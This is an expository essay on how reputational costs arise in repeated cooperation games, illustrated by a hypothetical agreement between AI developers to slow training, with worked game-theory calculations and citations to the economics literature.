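# Reputational costs in cooperation games: why they arise from repeated dealing and observation, and why a policy cannot simply impose them

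## What reputational costs are and who imposes them

A reputational cost is what a party loses when others learn how it behaved and therefore treat it worse in later dealings. Economists and political scientists use such costs to explain why people, firms and states often keep agreements that no court will enforce. Law and economics scholars class them as non-legal sanctions, and the bibliography of *Non-Legal Sanctions (Social Sanctions and Reputation)*, in the Encyclopedia of Law & Economics, lists work on them alongside studies of customary law and social norms.

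Suppose two AI developers, A and B, agree not to train any system above a set capability level until they pass a list of safety tests. A waits, but B secretly goes ahead.

If the agreement is legally binding and carries a fine, an authority that discovers the breach orders B to pay it. The law sets the amount, or at least a range, and officials can collect it whether or not anyone else cares what B did. Such a fine is an imposed sanction, meaning that a rule states its size and what triggers it, and a body with the power to enforce it does so.

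B's breach of the agreement has a reputational cost only if somebody learns of it and treats B differently as a result. Customers might move to A. Engineers might resign or turn down job offers, and investors might demand a larger share of the company for the same money. A government might stop buying from B. A itself might abandon the agreement or refuse to sign the next one. Each party decides for itself and may have reasons to do nothing. A customer may prefer B's product, and an investor may value B's new lead more than B's word.

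The example is simplified, but AI companies have begun to discuss agreements much like it. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The company thought this would require the leading labs to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Three months later, within nine hours on a single Saturday, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed common safety standards, limits on the rate of progress, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition and the profit motive among the obstacles.

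On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page on which they accepted four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called it "morally binding" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord carries no fines, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Courts could even work against agreements of this kind. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes an antitrust suit alleging that four developers broke the law by coordinating a slowdown. Apart from the signatories' own scruples and the prospect of future legislation, the deterrent to a breach is how others would treat the company that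 committed it.

### From one round to many

Game theorists would start with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied in 1950. Each player either cooperates, which here means keeping the agreement, or breaches it, which game theorists call defection. Let the payoffs be these:

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
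| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A breaches** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A keeps the agreement, B gets 3 by breaching and 2 by keeping it. If A breaches, B gets 1 by breaching and 0 by keeping it. Breaching pays B one point more either way, so B does not need to guess what A will do. A can reason the same way, so both breach and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition that breaching against a cooperator pays best, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual breach, then cooperating against a breach.

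Mutual breach is the only equilibrium of this game. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either developer could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by cheating.

A fine changes the table directly. If an authority detects every breach and charges F points for it, a developer who breaches gets 3 − F against a cooperator and 1 − F against another breacher. Any fine above 1 then makes keeping the agreement the better choice, whatever the other developer does. If the authority catches only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 2. Legislators can calculate this in advance because F is exogenous, meaning that someone outside the game sets it and the players' choices do not change it.

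Reputation matters only when there are later dealings, so a reputational cost cannot simply be subtracted from the table in the same way. If A and B play once and never deal with anyone again, nobody is left to treat B worse. Game theorists therefore study repeated games, in which the players face the same table round after round and remember what happened, so A can respond in a later round if B breaches in this one.

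How much that prospect matters to B depends on whether there will be another round and how much B cares about it. The discount factor, δ, combines the two into a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. If B values next year's profits at 90 percent of this year's, and sees an 80 percent chance that the agreement will still matter next year, δ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The weight shrinks with every further round, so a point ten rounds away is worth about a third of a point today at a δ of 0.9, and about a thousandth at 0.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash observed in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that a fixed chance that the game will end has the same effect as a fixed rate of interest on the payoffs.

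In theory, cooperation breaks down when the players know which round is the last. Suppose two developers know that their agreement will end after ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both breach. In the ninth, both know that the other will breach in the tenth whatever they do, so they breach then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people seldom play this way until the last few rounds, and even a slight doubt about whether the other player is strictly rational can make cooperation worthwhile. The theory is still relevant to AI. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) raises the concern that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once, which would weaken each developer's reason to cooperate.

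Even when players expect a long future together, what one loses by breaching depends on the other's strategy. Suppose that A cooperates until it sees a breach and then never cooperates again, a strategy called grim trigger. If B breaches, it loses a long run of good rounds. Now suppose that A breaches in every round no matter what B does. B then loses nothing later by breaching, because A would have treated it just as badly anyway. Constant mutual breach is an equilibrium of the repeated game however much the players care about the future, and grim trigger by both players can also be one if they care enough. The same payoffs and discount factor are therefore compatible with a large reputational cost or none. The cost is endogenous, meaning that the players' own choices within the game determine it.

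Customers, staff and investors can also walk away, an option that the table leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an "optional" version of the game, in which either player may decline to play and take a payoff between those of mutual breach and mutual cooperation. If that payoff is 1.5, someone who expects B to breach does best to stay away, since dealing with B would bring at most 1. Leaving hurts B and serves the leaver's own interest. But if the payoff from staying away falls to 0.5, perhaps because no other company sells a comparable product, a customer does better to keep dealing with B even when they know it cheats.

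The prisoner's dilemma does not fit every race between developers. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 points each in a round if both choose the unsafe option and only 1 each if both choose the safe one, so within a single round they have no shared interest in safety. The dilemma appears over the whole race, because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. Developers who put the risk below that level would have little reason to want an agreement on safety, and little reason of their own to punish anyone for breaking it.

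Real agreements are also less clear-cut than a choice between two moves. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest in safety to different degrees and fall short unintentionally, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping its promise. Parties that cannot agree on what counts as a breach are unlikely to agree on when to respond to one.

### Three claims, and the case against them

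The thesis that reputational costs arise from other parties' choices, and that a policy cannot simply impose them, combines three claims, and evidence could support one while undermining another.

*A rule cannot fix the size of a reputational cost.* A legislature can order B to pay $100 million, but it cannot order B's customers to trust B less or decide how much engineers mind working there. If it forbids public agencies to buy from B, the loss of those contracts is an imposed sanction, much like a fine. Reputational loss is any further loss caused by parties who were free to act otherwise. It would be evidence against this claim if very different companies lost about the same amount after an authority published similar breaches under the same rule.

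A rule can change the conditions that produce reputational costs. It can require inspections, protect employees who report a breach, oblige companies to publish test results, or make it easier for customers to switch. In a repeated game, such rules affect what players can see and what they gain by responding. Askell and colleagues expect what players can see to matter a great deal in AI, because buyers cannot judge for themselves how safe a complex model is and may learn too late if they wait for accidents. They call openness "critical in allowing reputation to play its stabilizing role in cooperation". Evidence that disclosure and inspection do not change anyone's behavior would count against this claim.

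*Treating the cost as a constant leads to wrong predictions about policy.* A fixed number suits a fine, and *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a model of whether developers would join and obey an international agreement, uses one for the loss from a sanction. It suits reputation less well, because the loss depends on what other developers have done. A regulator might conclude from an earlier case that a developer who breaches loses 1.5 points' worth of business. Subtracting 1.5 from every breach in the table makes cooperation each developer's best choice whatever the other does, so the regulator decides that no fine is needed. But in the earlier case the customers left for a rival with a clean record. If A has breached as well, B's customers have nowhere better to go, and B may lose nothing. In that case, breaching is worth 1 to B and keeping the agreement is worth 0. The game then has two equilibria,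 one in which both developers comply and one in which both cheat, and the regulator has foreseen only the first.

A better reputation also does not always lead to more restraint. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which AI agents sell services without a lasting identity. In that model, a better reputation can make an agent more or less tempted to cheat, depending partly on how much it could extract by cheating and how much it earns by honest work. A policy that builds up reputations might therefore not improve conduct as hoped. The third claim would fail if models with a constant reputational cost predicted conduct as well as models in which other parties' responses vary.

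A serious objection is that disclosure and public censure are themselves policies. Officials who publish an adverse finding often do so because they expect customers and investors to react, and sometimes the reaction costs the company a great deal. Economists have been trying to measure such losses for decades; Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott published an article on the reputational penalty for corporate fraud in 1993. Askell and colleagues themselves count public praise and criticism among the incentives that could encourage safe development. If a government can deliberately cause a large loss by a step it knows will work, denying that it "imposed" the loss can look like a quibble.

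Defenders of this view can add that fines also depend on people's choices. For a fine to impose much of a cost, an inspector has to find the breach, a prosecutor has to bring the case, a judge has to uphold the penalty, and the government has to collect it.

That is true, though incomplete, and it makes the difference between the two kinds of penalty one of degree. The difference is still considerable, because officials have a legal duty to apply a penalty whose amount the rule sets, while customers and investors have no duty to respond and may profit from not responding. How much this matters depends on how predictable their responses are. If a regulator could forecast the loss from publication about as well as the amount a fine would raise, the first claim would still be true but would matter very little to anyone drafting an agreement. If the same finding ruins one company and leaves another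 untouched, an agreement that relies on publicity alone may fail to deter the developer it was meant to restrain.

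## Theory: how repeated dealing produces the cost

Grim trigger is the simplest strategy for calculating a reputational cost. Suppose developers A and B both follow it. If B breaches first, it gets 3 in that round instead of 2. From the next round on, it gets 1 instead of 2, because A has stopped cooperating and B's best reply is to keep breaching.

Call the gain from one breach g and the loss in each later round L. Here both equal 1. B gives the next round a weight of δ, the round after that a weight of δ², and so on, so its total loss is

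δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = δL/(1 − δ).

This sum is the reputational cost of the breach and equals the fall in B's continuation value, the total value to B of all future rounds given how everyone will play from now on. B does best to keep the agreement if the cost is at least g, or equivalently if δ ≥ g/(g + L). With these payoffs, δ has to be at least 0.5. The cost is 4 when δ is 0.8, four times what B gains by cheating, and 9 when δ is 0.9.

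The figure of 4 assumes that A responds by breaching. If A instead walked away and each developer then earned the 1.5 points of the "optional" game, B would lose only half a point per round. The cost at a δ of 0.8 would be 2, and δ would have to be at least two-thirds to deter a breach. If customers and other outsiders turned against B as well, L would be larger.

The gain from cheating can also change. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984) finds that firms colluding without an explicit agreement are often more tempted to cheat when demand is high. At a δ of 0.8, grim trigger can deter a one-time gain of up to 4 points, so a single round in which cheating would gain 5 points could end cooperation that had lasted for years.

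### Detection and delay

The calculation so far assumes that A sees every breach at once. Suppose instead that A detects a breach with probability q, and that if A misses it then, it never finds out. A also cannot work out what happened from its own results. The expected cost to B is now qδL/(1 − δ), and deterrence requires

qδL/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

At a δ of 0.8, q must be at least 0.25. The threshold is the same for a developer that plans to cheat in every round until caught, because each time it cheats, it gains again but also risks being caught again. When q is exactly 0.25, B expects 10 points over the whole game whether it cheats this way or never cheats.

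Delay matters in a different way. Suppose that B starts a secret training program and keeps it running, and that A discovers it only after B has profited for k rounds. B gains g in each of those rounds and loses L in every round afterwards. Adding up both sides gives the condition

δᵏ ≥ g/(g + L).

At a δ of 0.8, B is still deterred if cheating goes undetected for three rounds, because B gains 2.44 points and later loses 2.56. If it goes undetected for four rounds, B gains 2.95 and loses only 2.05, so even certain detection comes too late to deter. A single breach is easier to deter because B gains only once. B would still lose more than it gained if A's response began as late as seven rounds afterwards.

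The table applies these formulas to other discount factors, with g and L still equal to 1.

| δ | Cost of a breach that A sees at once | Lowest detection probability that deters | Most rounds of continuous cheating before discovery that still deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | none is enough | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% | 13 |

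More frequent inspection helps deter cheating because it shortens the time in which a cheat can profit. Suppose that a round lasts a year, δ is 0.8, and inspectors start reporting every six months instead of every twelve. B can then gain about half a point before A responds, while the later losses are worth about 4.2 points. The losses are now more than eight times the gain, up from four times, although B is no more patient and A responds in the same way.

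### The error of treating the cost as fixed

Suppose an analyst studies an agreement between firms with a δ of 0.8 and correctly finds that a breach costs 4 points. The analyst then uses that figure to assess a second agreement with the same payoffs, whose parties think a next round is only half as likely, perhaps because they expect an AI breakthrough to end the competition. Halving that chance halves δ to 0.4, and the formula gives a cost of about 0.67, so the analyst has overstated the cost sixfold. The analyst would conclude that a breach leaves a developer 3 points worse off, when it actually leaves the developer a third of a point better off.

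Even 0.67 is too high, because it is what B would lose if A were still following grim trigger, and A has no reason to follow it when B is bound to breach. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which breaching in every round is the only equilibrium when δ is below one half. The same is true of the game between A and B, so at a δ of 0.4 both developers breach from the start. Neither has any cooperation to lose, and the reputational cost of a breach is therefore zero.

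Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticizes a similar mistake in economics, that of estimating how people behave under one policy and using the estimates to predict the effects of another. In one of his examples, suppliers see the price in their own market but cannot tell at once whether prices in general have risen. They produce more when prices are unexpectedly high, so past data show output rising with inflation. A government that kept inflation high to raise output permanently would fail, because suppliers would come to expect the inflation and would no longer produce more in response. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

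An analyst who applies the figure of 4 from one agreement to another makes the same kind of error, because the figure results from decisions people made under particular conditions. A new policy can change those conditions. For example, if a government announces that binding rules will replace a voluntary agreement in two years, it shortens the period of future dealing that gave the parties a reason to keep the agreement.

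Reputational costs may still be predictable. Lucas accepted that existing models forecast well over short periods, and thought economists had some hope of predicting the effects of a policy change if the government announced it as a clear rule that people understood. A regulator could likewise try to estimate the chance of detection, the likely response and δ, and recalculate the cost for each new case. That is harder than looking up a fine, partly because δ depends on what developers privately believe about the future.

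### Many equilibria under the same rules

Knowing the payoffs and δ exactly would still not be enough to calculate the cost. With a δ of 0.8, the game between A and B has at least these three equilibria:

- Both developers breach in every round, whatever has happened before. A further breach costs nothing.
- Both cooperate, and after any breach both cheat for two rounds and then return to the agreement. A breach costs 0.8 + 0.64, or 1.44 points, which is more than the 1 point it brings.
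- Both follow grim trigger, and a breach costs 4 points.

The text of the agreement could be identical in all three.

The general result is the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved a version that covers grim trigger. In this version, players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single-round game does. They sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good after a breach.

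Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to outcomes that need harsher threats. They start from the lowest payoff that the other players can force on a player who responds as well as possible. For A and B this is 1, because a developer who always breaches gets at least 1. With two sufficiently patient players, any feasible pair of average payoffs above that minimum can arise in equilibrium. With three or more players, the theorem also requires a condition ensuring that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

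Many of these equilibria fall well short of full compliance. Suppose that both developers keep the agreement in three rounds out of every five, and that B cheats in the other two while A complies. On average, A gets 1.2 points per round and B gets 2.4. A would get only 1 point per round if the agreement collapsed, so a patient A may tolerate the arrangement. B then loses nothing by cheating in those two rounds, but cheating in any other round would end the agreement.

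Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) make a similar argument about law in *Laws and Authority*. They argue that a law against an act does not directly change what a person gets by committing it. The law can change that payoff only through other people's behavior, which it affects only because people have coordinated beliefs about its effects. This supports the idea that drafters cannot write a reputational cost into an agreement. It also suggests that if the developers could settle on either grim trigger or constant cheating, a text that defines a breach and describes the expected response may help them settle on the better equilibrium. At a δ of 0.4, the same text would have no such effect because there is no better equilibrium.

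People who design AI agents to make contracts face the same problem. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* that games like theirs have a wide variety of equilibria, including some with no trade. They get around this by specifying how an agent should behave. One of their model agents honors a contract until it observes a violation by the other side, then acts purely in its own interest, much like a player using grim trigger. Designers can specify how their own agent responds to a breach, but they can't control agents that other people build.

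The folk theorem establishes which outcomes are possible, but not how often real parties end up in the bad ones. People may share habits or expectations that make one response far more likely than the rest. Reputational costs would then be more predictable than the theorem alone suggests.

### When the players know the end

As the ten-round example showed, a known last round can unravel cooperation back to the first. This reasoning requires the last round to have only one equilibrium, which is true of the prisoner's dilemma but not of every game.

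Suppose that after their tenth and final round A and B can open a joint testing center. Each gains 2 points if both join. A developer that joins alone loses 1 point, and one that stays out gets zero. Each therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so A can threaten to stay out if B cheats and carry out the threat without acting against its own interest. With a δ of 0.8, losing the center would reduce B's payoff by 1.6 points, which is enough to deter cheating even in the tenth round.

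Fudenberg and Maskin mention this exception and observe that results like the folk theorem may hold for a fixed number of rounds if the single-round game has several equilibria. Benoît and Krishna (1998) later derived the folk theorems from one model that covers both finite and infinite repetition. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that cooperation can last through most of a long but finite game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other would punish a breach even at its own expense.

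### Punishment that hurts the punisher

A threat deters only if B expects A to carry it out. In some games the punisher also loses points by punishing, so the players must threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish, and then anyone who fails to punish that failure. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 points a round while the offender is held to zero. To make the punisher go through with it, the others must threaten a longer punishment, and then an even longer one to enforce that. This eventually fails, because players who discount the future give little weight to the later rounds of a very long punishment.

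For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem with a fixed period in which each player holds down the other's payoff. The period restarts if either player deviates. Larger groups can promise to reward those who punish, but only if they can treat members differently. In another of their examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can hurt an offender without suffering just as much, and the folk theorem fails.

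Grim trigger between A and B passes the usual test of credibility. Once B has cheated and A expects it to go on cheating, A gets 1 by breaching and 0 by complying, so A has no reason to stop punishing B on its own. But each is getting 1 when both could get 2 by cooperating again. B might apologize and propose a fresh start, and A would gain by accepting. If B foresees this, it expects to lose very little by cheating.

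Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, consider grim trigger implausible for this reason when the players can talk after a breach. Under their stricter test, an equilibrium fails if it ever prescribes a course of play that both players would prefer to replace with another course it prescribes in different circumstances. Grim trigger fails because both players would rather go back to cooperating after a breach, while constant mutual breach passes because it never prescribes anything better.

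Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can still survive if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after B cheats, B has to keep the agreement for one round while A breaches it. B gets 0 in that round and A gets 3, and then both keep the agreement again. A has no reason to cancel the punishment because it gets more from that round than from cooperation. B accepts because refusing would gain it 1 point immediately but start the punishment again, which would lose it 1.6 points when δ is 0.8. The same loss deters the original breach, which also gains B only 1 point.

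In this version the reputational cost is 1.6 points, well below the 4 points under grim trigger. If the agreement concerns safety, punishing B also exposes people outside the agreement to the risk it was meant to reduce, because A may train without the agreed tests. Under grim trigger, both developers would skip the tests indefinitely. Making B pay compensation instead might avoid this, provided that B valued the agreement enough to pay.

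Fewer such bargains are possible in other games. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to charge the monopoly price. If the firms compete by setting prices, their collusion survives renegotiation only if each gets nearly a third of the joint profit, but about a ninth is enough if they compete by choosing quantities. In a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which both players get nothing when they make the same choice, no outcome better than the single-round equilibrium survives renegotiation.

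How much weight these results deserve depends on how readily parties forgive past breaches. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that if past conduct had no influence on later play, no threat would work and repetition could not support cooperation. Their intermediate position is that a past breach can affect who gets the better deal but cannot make both sides stick to an arrangement that hurts them both. Parties that cannot easily communicate, or whose leaders would be embarrassed to forgive a cheat, may come closer to grim trigger than this position allows.

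### Punishment by mistake

In the models so far, an effective deterrent is never used. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows that this no longer holds when players see each other's conduct only imperfectly. The paper models a cartel whose members agree to hold back output to keep prices high. The firms cannot see what the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces and also when demand is weak.

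The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all raise output to competitive levels for a fixed time and then go back to restricting it. A firm that secretly produces a little more earns extra profit now but raises the chance that the price falls below the trigger. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm cheats.

Weak demand still sometimes causes price wars, even though every firm knows that the others have kept the agreement. The firms carry out the punishment because each would have a reason to overproduce if they ignored low prices. Under the most profitable scheme, they accept less than monopoly profit in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter.

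Green and Porter illustrate this with a hypothetical industry that receives price data every week. In any normal week, the price has a 2.5 percent chance of falling below the trigger, which starts a punishment lasting ten weeks. The firms then have a price war about once a year and spend about a fifth of their time in one, although nobody cheats. The numbers are close to those Porter estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter regard that study as evidence that the industry may have worked this way, but admit that their assumptions are restrictive.

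False alarms also make cheating harder to deter. Suppose A and B, again with a δ of 0.8, both follow grim trigger, but each round has a 5 percent chance of an alarm even when both have complied. On average, the agreement collapses by accident after 20 rounds. To deter a breach, the chance of detecting it must now be at least 35 percent, up from 25 percent without false alarms. This is partly because a developer who complies also risks punishment, so only the additional risk from cheating deters. The agreement is also worth less to begin with, since it will probably fail at some point anyway.

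Shorter punishments limit the damage from errors, but they reduce the cost of a real breach. The parties therefore have to choose between an agreement that is easy to cheat on and one that an accident can destroy. This could be a common problem for AI developers, who may miss a safety commitment unintentionally.

Mistaken punishment also complicates measurement. An observer might take a price war as a sign that the cartel has failed, when the price war is helping to hold it together. The losses counted after an apparent breach may have fallen on innocent parties. And where monitoring is nearly perfect and the deterrent works, there may be no breaches to study.

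The firms in Green and Porter's model have to punish everyone because they cannot tell from a low price who caused it. An audit that named the developer responsible for a violation would let the others respond to that developer alone. But auditors make mistakes, so the parties would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they respond.

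## Theory: beliefs about character and punishment by outsiders

Grim trigger and the other strategies above produce a reputational cost even if no one's opinion of anyone changes. A responds to B's breach because A's strategy prescribes it, and A may have known from the start exactly what B was like. In everyday speech, though, a reputation is an opinion about someone's character. Game theorists represent character as a type, a lasting trait, such as being bound to keep promises, that other players cannot see and must infer. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behavior.

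### What a record reveals

Suppose customers see a 10 percent chance that a firm always keeps its promises, and expect any other firm to keep them half the time. After they see one kept promise, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the firm is the reliable type:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18.

The sum in brackets covers the two ways customers could have seen a promise kept. The same calculation works for longer records.

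| Record | Chance that the firm is the reliable type | Chance that it keeps its next promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 55% |
| One kept promise | 18% | 59% |
| Two kept promises | 31% | 65% |
| Five kept promises | 78% | 89% |
| Any record with one certain breach | 0% | 50% |

A customer deciding whether to buy cares about the figure in the last column. A breach cuts it from 89 percent to 50 for a firm with five kept promises, but only from 55 to 50 for a newcomer, so the established firm has more to lose. Whether it loses business depends on its customers. A customer who requires 80 percent would leave, while one who accepts 40 percent would stay.

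The effect of a breach also depends on how often ordinary firms keep their promises. If they kept nine in ten, a record of five kept promises would raise the chance that the firm is the reliable type to only 16 percent. A breach would then lower the chance that the firm keeps its next promise from about 92 percent to 90, so few customers would leave.

If outsiders know that a firm broke a promise, their belief that it is reliable falls to zero, because a reliable firm always keeps its promises. No later good conduct can raise that belief. Uncertain evidence lowers it less. Suppose an auditor reports a breach in 10 percent of the cases where the firm kept its promise, and misses 10 percent of real breaches. A reliable firm then gets a bad report 10 percent of the time, and an ordinary firm, which breaks half its promises, gets one 50 percent of the time. One bad report lowers a belief of 78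 percent to 42 percent, but a belief of 99 percent only to 95 percent.

### Why ordinary firms imitate reliable ones

Ordinary firms in the example keep half their promises by assumption. But a firm that understands how customers reason may keep more of them so that customers mistake it for the reliable type.

Economists first worked this out for a reputation for fighting competitors. In a game Reinhard Selten devised, a chain store faces one possible competitor in each of a series of towns. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, because there are no later competitors to scare off. So fighting in the second-to-last town can't deter the last competitor, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town, as it did to cooperation in the ten-round agreement. Every competitor therefore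 enters, even though fighting early seems like a good way to scare off later ones.

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) add a small chance that the store is a "strong" type that gains from fighting. In their worked example, this chance is 10 percent, and a competitor enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 50 percent. Competitors then stay out of all but the last three towns, however long the series. An ordinary store would fight entry in nearly all the earlier towns, because giving in once would prove it was ordinary, and every later competitor would enter.

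With three towns left, the competitor enters, and an ordinary store fights with probability one-third. If the store fights, the belief that it is strong rises from 10 to 25 percent, and the next competitor may stay out. If the store gives in, the belief drops to zero. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong store keeps competitors out while more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result for a store that never gains directly from fighting, but whose competitors suspect it of following a simple rule, such as always fighting. The more often the store expects to use its reputation, the more it will spend to acquire one. As the suspicion approaches zero, price wars almost never happen, but the prospect of one still deters some competitors.

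*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Player B thinks there is a small chance that player A can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. If A breaches after a round in which B cooperated, B learns that A is not the tit-for-tat type, and both players breach from then on. A therefore has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat even if it would prefer to cheat.

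With the payoffs used for A and B, no discounting and a 10 percent chance of the tit-for-tat type, their formula implies that A is certain to imitate tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain. That threshold is the same however long the game lasts, so A would play tit-for-tat for more than 900 rounds of a 1,000-round agreement, but the formula does not guarantee any imitation in a 50-round one. Kreps and colleagues note that cooperation may last much longer than the minimum the formula gives.

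The result also depends on what B suspects. Suppose the suspicion is instead that a player might simply prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Kreps and colleagues show that such doubt about only one player does not lead to cooperation, and that doubt about both makes long cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Similarly, Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 9* that a small chance that the store always gives in does not change the outcome of the chain-store game. To predict a reputational cost, an analyst therefore needs to know which traits observers consider possible, as well as what they can see.

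When two parties both have reputations to protect, a fight between them can also hurt both. Kreps and Wilson find that when the store and a single repeated competitor are each unsure how tough the other is, both may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give up first. Developers who wanted to look unyielding in a dispute over an alleged breach could get stuck in the same kind of fight.

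### What patience guarantees

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proves a more general result. One long-lived player faces a succession of opponents who each play once but observe all previous play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always follows the policy it would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in every equilibrium is at least close to what it would earn by committing to that policy.

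Wolitzky proves this by counting the rounds in which opponents can remain distrustful. For example, a firm might have the same payoffs as B. If a customer buys, the firm gets 2 for keeping its promise and 3 for cheating; if nobody buys, it gets 0 for keeping its promise and 1 for cheating. Customers buy if they think the firm is more likely than not to keep its promise. At the start, they believe there is a 10 percent chance that it always does.

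Whenever a customer stays away and the firm keeps its promise anyway, the belief at least doubles, because the customer gave that outcome a chance of no more than one half. Three such rounds raise the belief from 10 percent to at least 80, after which customers buy. A firm that always keeps its promises therefore loses at most three rounds of business, and its average payoff per round is at least 2δ³. This minimum is 1.94 when δ is 0.99, 1.46 when δ is 0.9 and 1.02 when δ is 0.8. The firm could get 1 by always cheating, and the minimum exceeds that only when δ is above about 0.79. If customers start with a belief of 1 percent, distrust can last six rounds, and δ has to exceed 0.89.

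This removes many of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. If the firm is patient enough, customers cannot keep expecting it to cheat every time, because it could profit by proving them wrong.

The guarantee does not extend to A and B, who both expect to be around for a long time. B may suspect that A will betray it as soon as it starts to cooperate, however often A has kept the agreement. B then never cooperates, so A never gets the chance to prove the suspicion wrong. Wolitzky describes a game in which two equally patient players want the same outcome, and each may be committed to it, yet an equilibrium exists in which both get almost nothing. Extra assumptions can restore the guarantee, for example that one player is far more patient and that both see each other's conduct with some noise. Still, the theory gives an AI developer stronger reason to build a reputation with a stream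 of customers than with a rival laboratory.

A policy that changes the stakes can have opposite effects depending on its size. In the chain-store game, the results of Li and Pei (2021) imply that a small subsidy to competitors makes the store fight harder to protect its reputation, while a large one removes its reason to fight.

### Reputations that wear out

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee concerns the firm's average payoff, measured from the start of the game. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson study what happens much later in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, final version published 2004). They assume that customers see only a noisy signal of what the firm did, and that any signal can follow any action. They prove that an ordinary firm cannot permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would not be an equilibrium in a single round, such as keeping promises in the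 prisoner's dilemma.

In the auditor example, when customers are 99 percent sure that a firm is reliable, one bad report lowers their belief only to 95 percent. The firm can cheat now and then without losing much of its reputation, because customers will put most bad reports down to error. But it is tempted again whenever its reputation recovers. The bad reports eventually become too frequent for error to explain, and customers learn that the firm is ordinary.

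Perfect observation prevents this gradual decline. If customers see every breach, the first one exposes the firm and can end cooperation at once, so the firm may never risk a breach. The two results are compatible because a patient firm can earn high profits for a long time before its reputation disappears. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows the same decline when the observer is also long-lived and the firm does not know what the observer believes.

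Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputation needs some way to renew uncertainty about types. Wolitzky describes two possibilities. The first is a small constant chance that the firm's type changes, perhaps through new owners, so customers never become certain and the firm always has a reason to maintain its reputation. The second is that customers may see only the recent past. In one such model, customers trust a firm more the longer it has gone without cheating, until the record they can see is completely clean. The firm then cheats and starts again, so an inspector in that market would be wrong to relax after years of good results.

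### When reputation fails or backfires

Concern for reputation can also make conduct worse. The standard example comes from Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003). Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and drivers cannot tell which. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. An honest one wants to do the right repair, but looks more like a dishonest one with every engine replacement.

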